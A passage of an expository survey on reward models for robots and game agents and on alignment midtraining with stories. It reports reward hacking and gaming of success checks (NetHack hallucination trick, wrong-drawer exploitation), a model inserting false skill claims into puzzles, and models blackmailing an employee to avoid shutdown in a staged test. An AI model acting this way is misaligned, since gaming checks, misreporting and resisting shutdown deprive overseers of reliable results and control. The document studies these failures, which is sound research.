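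The robot succeeded in every recording for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of recordings, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Its round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish them from it.

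These results used plain cosine similarity. In a separate check on kneeling, the baseline brought the rewards closer to human labels, but it didn't make any of the three failed poses succeed.

The scene's appearance mattered more. In the simulator's original colours, the trained robot knelt in 36% of recordings. Repainting the robot and its background more realistically raised this to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The robot learned to kneel only with rewards from the largest of four CLIP models. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards.

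### MineCLIP: learning from narrated videos

A single picture can't show movement, and Minecraft's square animals don't look much like the ones in web photographs. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore trained MineCLIP, a video version of CLIP, on 640,000 short clips from YouTube videos of people playing the game, paired with what the players were saying. MineCLIP compares a command such as "shear a sheep" with the agent's last 16 frames.

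The command also competes with others, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". MineCLIP estimates the probability P that the video shows the right one out of N commands, and the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

The reward is the probability minus the level of chance, with a minimum of zero. With four commands, chance is 0.25, so a probability of 0.7 earns 0.45 and a probability of 0.2 earns nothing. Without this subtraction, the success rate for hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero.

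The table compares this reward with one the researchers wrote by hand for each task, using information from inside the game. The last column shows agents rewarded only for finishing.

| Task | MineCLIP | Handwritten reward | Reward for finishing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
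| fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the handwritten rewards because the difference isn't statistically significant. But the average success rates are 37% and 45%, and results varied so much between training runs that eight tasks could hardly have revealed a difference of that size. The comparison with ordinary CLIP, in the last column, is more convincing, because CLIP without the Minecraft videos gave no successes on any of the eight tasks.

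In all eight tasks, however, the MineCLIP agent also received a reward from the game's own code when it completed the task. The code detected the event, and MineCLIP only guided the agent towards it. Four other tasks had no such code: finding an ocean, finding a portal, digging a hole and laying carpet. For these, MineCLIP supplied the whole reward and was also used to determine whether the agent had succeeded. The resulting success rates ranged from 33% to 98%.

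Fan and colleagues checked that judgement against human labels for 200 recordings per task. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It was at least 97 out of 100 for the easier events, but 79 for building a farm and 64 for building a house. If the house test had equal numbers of positive and negative clips, a program that always answered yes would have scored 67.

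The agents also learned behaviour that MineCLIP scored highly but that wasn't useful. When the goal was a stationary object such as a portal, an agent could learn to stare at it from a distance. The researchers fixed this by rewarding the change in P instead of P, as the progress models for household robots do. Agents in training also jerk the camera about, which people seldom do in videos, and this made the rewards less accurate. The researchers added a penalty for jerky movement.

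### Asking whether it happened

A designer can also show the model a video and ask a yes-or-no question. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) did this with Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about images and videos. A typical question was "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" For each of three settings, the researchers separately trained Flamingo further on recordings that people had labelled as successes or failures. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

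- In a simulated house, with about 547,000 labelled recordings for training, Flamingo scored 83% on new recordings of familiar tasks. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, it scored 59%. People score about 88%, because they sometimes disagree.
- With a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, it scored 94% to 96% on insertion and 82% to 87% on removal, after training on about 102,000 demonstrations.
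- On videos that people had filmed of their own daily activities, such as scooping ice cream, it scored 99% on the training clips but only 62% on new videos.

The last setting is the closest to the events in ordinary stories, and there the detector was only slightly better than guessing.

Flamingo performed well when a familiar scene changed. When the researchers switched to a camera behind the basket of gears, its scores fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. Scores for six detectors built for the individual gear tasks fell by 12 to 48 points, and three were then within four points of guessing. Adding unrelated objects to the basket lowered Flamingo's scores by at most 4.5 points.

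Du and colleagues then had robots imitate only the demonstrations that Flamingo judged successful, and these robots completed 55% to 75% of their trials. But the researchers didn't use Flamingo to reward a robot learning by trial and error. A learning agent also tries things that people trying to do the task properly would not demonstrate. The researchers say the effects of false positives and false negatives need further study before anyone uses such a detector as a reward.

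### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly use recordings of real robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score 2,831 recordings from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and compared the scores with labels that people had checked. The average error was 0.69 points for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the purpose had the lowest average error, 0.67. Errors varied widely between scenes and robots. GPT-5's average error, for example, was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another.

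Most public recordings of robots show successes, so they give a model few failures to learn from. Stories about well-behaved protagonists have the same gap. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different commands or cutting the videos short. Training a smaller version of their model without these examples raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45.

They also used their larger model to reward a real robot, which then attempted each task 20 times.

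| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 attempts per cell, only the larger differences are informative. Still, judgments from a model that had never seen either task produced most of the improvement that a human's judgments did.

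When a model's judgements are used as rewards, the most harmful error is usually accepting a failure as a success. *Guardian* (2025) presents a model trained to spot failed robot actions, which recognised 91% of successes but only 76% of failures. Suppose it judged the drawer robot before training, when 10% of attempts succeeded. In 100 attempts, it would accept about 9 of the 10 successes and 22 of the 90 failures, so about seven in ten rewards would go to failures. The robot could still learn, because a success would earn a reward nearly four times as often as a failure. Learning breaks down when the model accepts one kind of failure nearly every time, because the robot can then collect rewards without doing the task.

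The models' errors seem to cluster in certain kinds of task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The models did very well when an object visibly moved to the right place, but performed close to chance when success depended on contact between parts. No model exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks of that kind. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to predict success.

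A stricter threshold can reduce this tendency. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model's plain yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, and counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. Someone has to choose this threshold, as with Quixote's similarity threshold.

Newer general-purpose models still make elementary mistakes. In one recording in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot drops a product into the wrong basket, yet Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both keep raising their progress scores, and Opus ends at full progress. One recording can't show how common this error is, but it is relevant to norms because it involves the right action with the wrong object or place.

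The camera can also hide the result. In another recording from the same work, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A camera on the robot's wrist never shows the bottle opener going in, and most models gave that view less credit than a view from the front. Withholding credit is reasonable when the evidence is missing, but the robot then gets less reward for a task it did correctly. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) addresses changes of camera by giving a reward model the camera's position and two views at once, and adapts a separate model for each task. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues that models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations often misjudge scenes that have the same meaning but look different.

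The wording of the event can also change the score a model gives. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) kept 2,390 recordings fixed and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. In one case, a model scored the same recording 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl."

The largest changes came from rewriting an action as a goal state, or the reverse. Under these rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both failing and passing scores to 61% of the recordings, GPT-5.1 to 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also helped decide which rewrites kept the original meaning, which may have made its result look better. Each recording had at least five rewrites and one contradiction was enough to count, so a single rewrite changed the verdict less often, about 10%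 of the time for GPT-5.1.

Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help, although using larger models had worked in the CLIP experiments. Training on scored recordings did help. The two RoboReward models, which were trained this way, contradicted themselves on 9% and 11% of recordings.

This instability affects which behaviour a robot would learn from. Jeung and colleagues had models choose the best of 20 recordings of a task. Flash-Lite's choices had an average true score of 3.22, barely better than the 3.16 for choosing at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices averaged 3.98, and always choosing the best recording would have given 4.56.

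### What people still write

These systems replace the list of matching states and actions, but each still depends on several choices that a person makes.

| System | Text | Comparison or labels | What counts as success | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with the humanoid | one sentence per pose | optional baseline sentence | no cut-off in the reward | fixed camera, repainted scene |
| MineCLIP | one short command | competing commands | a better match than chance | the player's view, last 16 frames |
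| Flamingo | a question built from a template | human labels of success and failure | "yes", with a rule for combining clips | chosen camera, 8 frames per clip |
| RoboReward | an instruction | recordings scored from 1 to 5 | a written description of each score | recording of the whole attempt |

Most of these choices take little work. Writing "a humanoid robot kneeling" is far easier than defining kneeling through joint angles, and the same model can judge a new pose from a new sentence. But small choices can have large effects, as the repainted robot and the subtraction of 1/N show, and the designer usually needs some correct labels to check whether she chose well.

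She also has to supply the list of events. All of these systems judge one description at a time, and none of them extracts events from a story or keeps track of their order. Fan and colleagues suggest a way to add this. They had GPT-3 break some tasks into steps. To bring a pig into the Nether, another world in the game, the steps were to find a pig, attach a lead to it, and lead it through a portal. A program could give MineCLIP one step at a time and move on when the step was complete. They didn't try this, but it would be much like a single branch of Quixote's trajectory tree, with a video model in place of the hand-made event mapping. The program would also need a threshold for deciding when each step was complete.

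### Buying and stealing on camera

None of the tasks in the MineCLIP, humanoid or gear experiments depends on who owns an object or whether someone agreed to an action. RoboReward's scale measures how well the final state satisfies the instruction, so ownership affects the score only if the instruction mentions it. Zhang and colleagues say a progress model should keep its meaning when the task, the observations, the robot or the manner of execution changes, but they don't list a change of owner. High accuracy on these tests is therefore little evidence that a model can recognise theft.

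If an honest customer and a thief look alike while holding a loaf, any model that bases its reward on a single picture will give them the same reward. The bakery example has the same problem when there is no record of payment.

Theft would still earn more if the two pictures had equal rewards. Suppose a visit to the bakery lasts 100 steps, a picture of the robot holding a loaf earns 0.8 at each step, and any other picture earns 0.5. The thief has the loaf after four actions and the customer after nine. Without discounting, the thief's total is 79.1 and the customer's is 77.6.

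Video helps if the difference was visible earlier. A model given the whole visit could answer "Did the robot pay before it took the bread?" But MineCLIP takes only the last 16 frames, which may not include the payment. Even a full recording may not show whether the robot paid, because holding a card just above a card reader looks much like paying. The FailBench results suggest that models are especially poor at this kind of distinction.

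In other cases, the difference isn't visible on video. A video of someone riding away on a neighbour's bicycle can look the same whether the neighbour agreed by phone to lend it or the rider is stealing it. Helping and hindering can be just as hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on what somebody wants. A robot that moves a chair away from a table helps a person who wants to sweep the floor and hinders one who wants to sit down. A longer video might show a broom or an annoyed face, but the robot may get its reward before either appears.

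A model could still score above chance on such events by using visible signs that often accompany them, such as a shopping basket or a furtive glance. A reward based on those signs would teach the robot to look like a customer. A prompt that forbids theft wouldn't reliably fix this in a CLIP model, because such models often get negation wrong.

Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will be wrong if the text doesn't contain enough information about what people want. For social events, the picture can lack information too. A designer could give the model the missing facts in words, for example that the neighbour owns the bicycle and has lent it. Instead of using a camera, she could also check the shop's payment records to see whether someone had paid for the loaf. Either way, she has to know that payment or permission matters and connect it to the event herself.

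## NetHack: triggering the detector without the event

In the game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle. It learned instead to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the Oracle. The task's success check counted this as a win. The check is wrong only in rare circumstances, but a learning agent can seek them out. Crediting an event only once, a common defence against misplaced reward, would not have helped.

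### Rewards from a language model's preferences

NetHack dates from 1987 and sends the player down through a dungeon full of monsters, with a new layout in every game. On 10% to 20% of screens it prints a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" These messages are event reports that the game's programmers have already written. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had a language model judge which events were good, in three stages:

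1. Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of messages from recorded games and picked the better one, or neither. The dataset held 500,000 pairs. The prompt told the model to prefer agents that maximise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.
2. A small network learned to give each message a number r, so that message a beats message b with probability eʳᵃ / (eʳᵃ + eʳᵇ).
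3. An agent played the game and earned r / N³ for each message, where N is the number of times that message had appeared in the current game. Messages that scored below the median earned nothing.

A repeated message therefore pays an eighth as much the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time.

On the ordinary game, an agent trained only on these rewards scored higher than one trained on the score itself. It also killed its pet less often, in about 33% of games compared with 99%, though the 33% figure varied a lot between runs. The pet's safety depended on the prompt, however. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to prefer combat, the message "Really attack the little dog?" rose in the ranking.

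### Hallucinating the Oracle

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a test for learning agents, includes a task that pays only for reaching the Oracle. She stands somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon, and the original agents reached her in at most 0.02% of games. Klissarov and colleagues combined the task's reward with their own, and their agent succeeded in about 30%. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, give 40%.)

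The agent almost never went past the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stood near a monster without attacking it, and if the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the check only tests whether a nearby character *appears* to be the Oracle.

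The handwritten check therefore failed, not the language model's rewards. Klissarov and colleagues don't count how many wins came from hallucination, but nearly all of them must have, since the Oracle is never on the first level. When they changed the check to reject hallucinating players, the agent still reached the real Oracle in some games, but it succeeded less often.

They use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own, but an agent that maximises their sum misbehaves. Their evidence is that an agent with only the task's reward never found the trick. But that agent made no meaningful progress at all, so its failure to find the trick isn't very informative. The check was already faulty, and the language model's rewards seem to have made the agent good enough at surviving and fighting to trigger the fault. A reworded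 prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went downstairs and looked for the Oracle as intended, a difference that a designer could hardly have predicted from the two prompts.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in Minecraft. Clicking an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment makes the item appear without anyone crafting it. The reward code counted the item as obtained, and the agent learned to collect these useless copies.

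### Three different faults

An agent can collect reward for the wrong behaviour in at least three ways, and they need different remedies.

- A *wrong match* counts a common action as an event that it isn't. If the bakery's detector reports a purchase whenever the robot takes a loaf, even a robot that acts at random will receive false rewards.
- *Gaming* exploits an error that ordinary behaviour hardly ever triggers. The yellow mold is an example.
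- *Treating means as ends* needs no error in the detector. The agent really does complete a step towards the goal, and then repeats the step or stays there because the step itself pays.

A designer can find a wrong match by checking the detector on recordings of ordinary behaviour. Gaming may appear only after training, when the agent has learned to look for the error. Treating means as ends would remain a problem even with a perfect detector. The faults can also occur together. In Robbery World, the robber who kept showing his gun was first rewarded because of a wrong match, and then chose plots that earned the reward repeatedly.

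### One game in ten thousand

Suppose that a player hallucinates the Oracle by chance in one of every 10,000 ordinary games. A designer who tested the check on ordinary play would find it right 99.99% of the time. Suppose also that a trained agent could earn the same reward of 50 in 2% of games by reaching the real Oracle, or in 30% by deliberately hallucinating her.

- Going down the dungeon earns 0.02 × 50 = 1 per game on average.
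- Looking for a yellow mold earns 0.30 × 50 = 15.

The one-in-10,000 figure appears in neither line and affects only how long the agent takes to find the trick by chance. Over 50,000 games, the chance of at least one lucky hallucination is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. One reward may not teach the agent much, but the agent can start learning from it. Making the error ten times rarer would delay the discovery without changing which plan earns more reward. A designer therefore needs to know how often the detector fails when an agent is trying to make it fail, and tests on ordinary behaviour don't measure that.

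### When a step pays better than the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a world with three states. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of moving it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

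The designer wants the goal, but also gives a small reward of M/20 for the intermediate step, since that is on the way. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages per move are:

| What the agent does | True reward | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| moves on to the goal each time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| stays at the intermediate step | −1 | 5 |

In this example, the agent stays at the intermediate step for ever whenever ε is below 1/19, which is the worst it can do by the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for the same three states. If M is large enough and ε small enough, even slightly confusing a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward it leads to, produces the worst behaviour. They expect the same in any world where the agent can't reach the goal often but can easily repeat a worthless step towards it, though they haven't proved this.

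They also show how the confusion can arise without anyone adding a bonus. If people compare short clips of behaviour and prefer the ones that look likely to lead to a good outcome, a standard learning method treats that likelihood as reward. In an older experiment they discuss, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung.

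Motif's rewards have this property too. Llama 2 ranked "The door opens." highly because of what might be behind the door, and Klissarov and colleagues say this makes the reward resemble a measure of value. They count it as a strength, since the agent is rewarded long before it achieves anything. But when they stopped dividing the reward by N³, the agent looped endlessly, seeking out armour and weapons that its actions didn't let it use.

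The same confusion arises easily with stories, because most of the sentences in a story about an errand describe means to an end. Quixote, for example, rewards an agent for going to the bank, which people do only to get something else done.

### Agents that exploit learned rewards

The check in NetHack was handwritten, but agents also exploit learned detectors. The clearest and newest evidence comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from the reward model Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong drawers by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. RoboReward,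 the other reward model tested, had the same effect as Robometer.

They then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each type of reward. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

Robometer had seemed accurate because most failures accomplish little and are easy to recognise. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

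Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises large departures from the initial behaviour. Each outcome's new share is proportional to its old share times e^(score/τ), where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. In an example with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, the invented scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and τ is 0.25. After training, the shares are about 52%, 29% and 19%. The share of wrong drawers roughly doubles, even though they score below successes, because they mostly replace failures that score much lower.

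The same reasoning let them predict which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

By the definitions above, this is closer to a wrong match than to gaming, because the robot already often opened the wrong drawer before training, and optimisation made it do so more often.

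Other studies from 2026 report similar problems:

- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models that handle images and text. Larger models and rewards that take the correct answer into account reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. Rewarding certain keywords as evidence could create new shortcuts.
- In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and a vision-language model supplied the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

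Two earlier cases are similar. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that their agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* received reward even for falling off cliffs. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from the same year in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments saying that the puzzles required skills the code didn't involve, and the second copied these claims into its labels.

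### Crediting an event once, or crediting progress

The simplest defence against repetition is to reward each event only once, as Quixote's trajectory tree does. Motif's division by N³ is a softer version. Both need a rule for what counts as the same event. Motif treats events as the same only if their text matches exactly, so killing a newt and killing a gecko each earn the full reward. Rewarding each event only once doesn't prevent gaming, because the agent that hallucinated the Oracle needed only one reward.

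A more general method comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the bank in Pharmacy World has a potential of 10 inside and 0 outside, and γ = 0.9, going in earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Coming out earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it happens one step later, so the two bonuses cancel. Over a whole episode, all the potentials between the first and last states cancel in the same way. If the final state has a potential of 0, every route from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which route is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that only bonuses of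 this form are guaranteed to leave the best route unchanged, unless the designer knows more about the world.

The extra rewards can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect on learning as starting the agent with better estimates of Q. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work in robotics has instead used simpler bonuses that can change the best behaviour.

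The guarantee also means that potentials wouldn't have stopped the agent from hallucinating the Oracle. This is a problem for learning from stories, because Quixote's rewards are meant to change the best plan. Potentials suit events that are only a means to an end, such as going to the bank, but paying for the medicine needs an ordinary reward. Both kinds of event appear in stories in the same tone, so someone has to tell them apart.

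### Second detectors and retraining

Adding a second detector helps if the two fail in different situations. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one detector to choose the image that the other judges. A program compares each camera image with generated pictures of a completed task. If none is similar enough, the attempt earns no success reward. Otherwise, a vision-language model judges the most similar camera image. In a test where a robot had to close a tap, the model recognised every success and every failure when the arm was roughly where an expert's would be. When the arm was somewhere else, it recognised only 20% of successes and 80% of failures. An agent learning by trial and error spends much of its time in such positions, so the choice of image matters.

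Robots trained this way outperformed those trained with five other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks and all three real ones. But both detectors use the same camera, so neither could distinguish a borrowed bicycle from a stolen one.

Luo and colleagues instead use one detector twice. They render the recording again with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and score that version too. In the new version, a robot that opened the wrong drawer appears to have opened nothing. With this reward, success in the simulator rose by 14.1 points, while opening the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9. The method requires no human labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene and assumes that the instruction names everything that should move.

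They also propose checking a reward model before training by scoring the untrained robot's attempts. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, but it can only reveal problems with behaviour that appears in those attempts. An untrained NetHack agent would be unlikely to eat a yellow mold and then stand peacefully beside a monster, so a similar check would probably have missed that trick.

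The remaining option is to retrain the detector on what the agent does after it has learned. Klissarov and colleagues skipped this step for simplicity, so their reward network learned only from another agent's games. Retraining the network wouldn't have repaired the handwritten check, but they repaired that also by looking at the trained agent's behaviour. They saw the hallucinations and wrote a stricter test. Each round of correction needs a reliable judge of the new behaviour. If the judge is another language model that reads only the game's messages, it may miss the same things as before.

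Marklund and colleagues doubt that such repairs ever end, since an agent that loses one shortcut to reward may find another. Each repair also requires somebody to suspect a problem and look for it. In NetHack, a success rate of 30% was the best reported without human demonstrations, and anyone who saw only that number had no reason to watch the games.

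## Language-model agents trained on stories

The systems in the earlier sections all need a table, a classifier or a model that processes camera images to link the agent's actions to story events. A developer can leave this part out with a language-model agent. She trains the model on documents in which an AI behaves well, then lets it act by writing text and calling tools, without specifying which command counts as which event. In experiments from 2026, such training changed the choices models made in written dilemmas and made them less likely to blackmail someone in a staged test. In other experiments, however, the effect faded when the model had tools, or a few contrary examples reversed it even though the model still endorsed the norm.

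### Training without an event mapping

A language model learns by predicting text. If a document consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) x₁, x₂, …, training adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which makes each token more probable given the ones before it. Developers first do this with a vast amount of web text, in a stage called pretraining. Midtraining continues in the same way on a smaller collection that they have chosen. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning.

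Suppose the midtraining documents include a story about an AI that finds a flaw in some code and reports it. Training on the story makes the sentence "it reported the flaw" more probable. The model later works as an agent in a company, where reporting a flaw means writing a command that emails the security team. Training can make this command more probable too, even though it doesn't appear in the story, because the model uses the same weights to predict both, and pretraining has already connected flaws, security teams and emails in many other texts.

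Quixote's designers could find a wrong match in a table and correct it, but a language model has no such table. Training on stories also involves no reward. Rewards come later, during reinforcement learning, and may have nothing to do with the stories.

### Adding good examples to pretraining

Web text contains many descriptions of AI behaving badly, perhaps because a machine that turns on its makers makes a better story than one that does its job. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained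 on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and did the right thing (for one model) or the wrong thing (for the other). These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a dilemma and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated documents about similar scenarios for 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

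| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit remained after post-training with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. (The last column uses a prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.) The model trained on bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, which is harder to explain. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of training, the result was in the expected direction, with a rate of 42% to 43% after post-training. They trained one model of each kind, so chance differences between training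 runs could explain some of this.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect comes from how similar the documents are to the test. The second column is the best evidence against this, because its questions had no matching documents and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and on the same kinds of risk.

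Actual stories did much worse than documents written about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and a set of 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a story about a good companion to a decision about its own successor.

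### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more success with stories. Its main test puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email. From the emails, the model learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude's safety training had covered too little besides chat. When the model had tools and faced a dilemma, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction story would go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

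They therefore had a pretrained model write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't written about blackmail or the other tests. A much larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to such documents lowered misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Those stories describe the character's reasons and feelings, and many are about ordinary awkward conversations with users.

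Training a model on the reasons for good conduct seems to work better than training it on the conduct alone. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which the *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts, and produced better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. None of those chats shows the assistant using a tool to resolve a dilemma of its own, so the model must have generalized from giving advice to its own actions.

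For the stories, however, the researchers used a comparison model that wasn't trained on any. They didn't train another on an equal amount of stories about badly behaved AIs or about unrelated subjects. They say they don't know what in the stories produces the effect.

### The same experiment with bad examples

OpenAI ran a comparison of that kind with different documents in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then gave all three fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

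- On the two-choice questions, good documents beat no documents, and no documents beat bad ones. The gaps were smaller than in the original study.
- On five of seven chat tests, good and bad documents gave similar results. Both copies did at least as well as the third on every test.
- On tests with tools, which included secret rule-breaking and coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

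One of the chat tests was a version of the blackmail scenario. Documents in which an AI behaves well helped more than documents in which it behaves badly, but even the latter gave a better result than no documents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make the topic of AI misconduct more prominent in the model. Some of the improvement in Claude could have the same cause, though that explanation fits less well with stories about ordinary conversations.

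OpenAI tried only one dataset and mixed nothing else into the midtraining, so better documents might still work. But the result shows that a model's success on questions close to its training text poorly predicts how it behaves when using tools.

### When later training disagrees

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they chose learning environments that target harmlessness, so the later training had the same aim as the documents. For most products, a fairer test would be whether the benefits last through training with other aims.

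*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an artificial case. An AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. It can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews with the fewest runs that year, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. These examples teach the task without showing whether the dispatcher is following the charter or minimising cost.

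When the two motives later called for different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers took the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples fit both motives, and the documents determined which one each model followed, as advocates hope they will.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the profit-trained model's rate fell from 92% to 46%.

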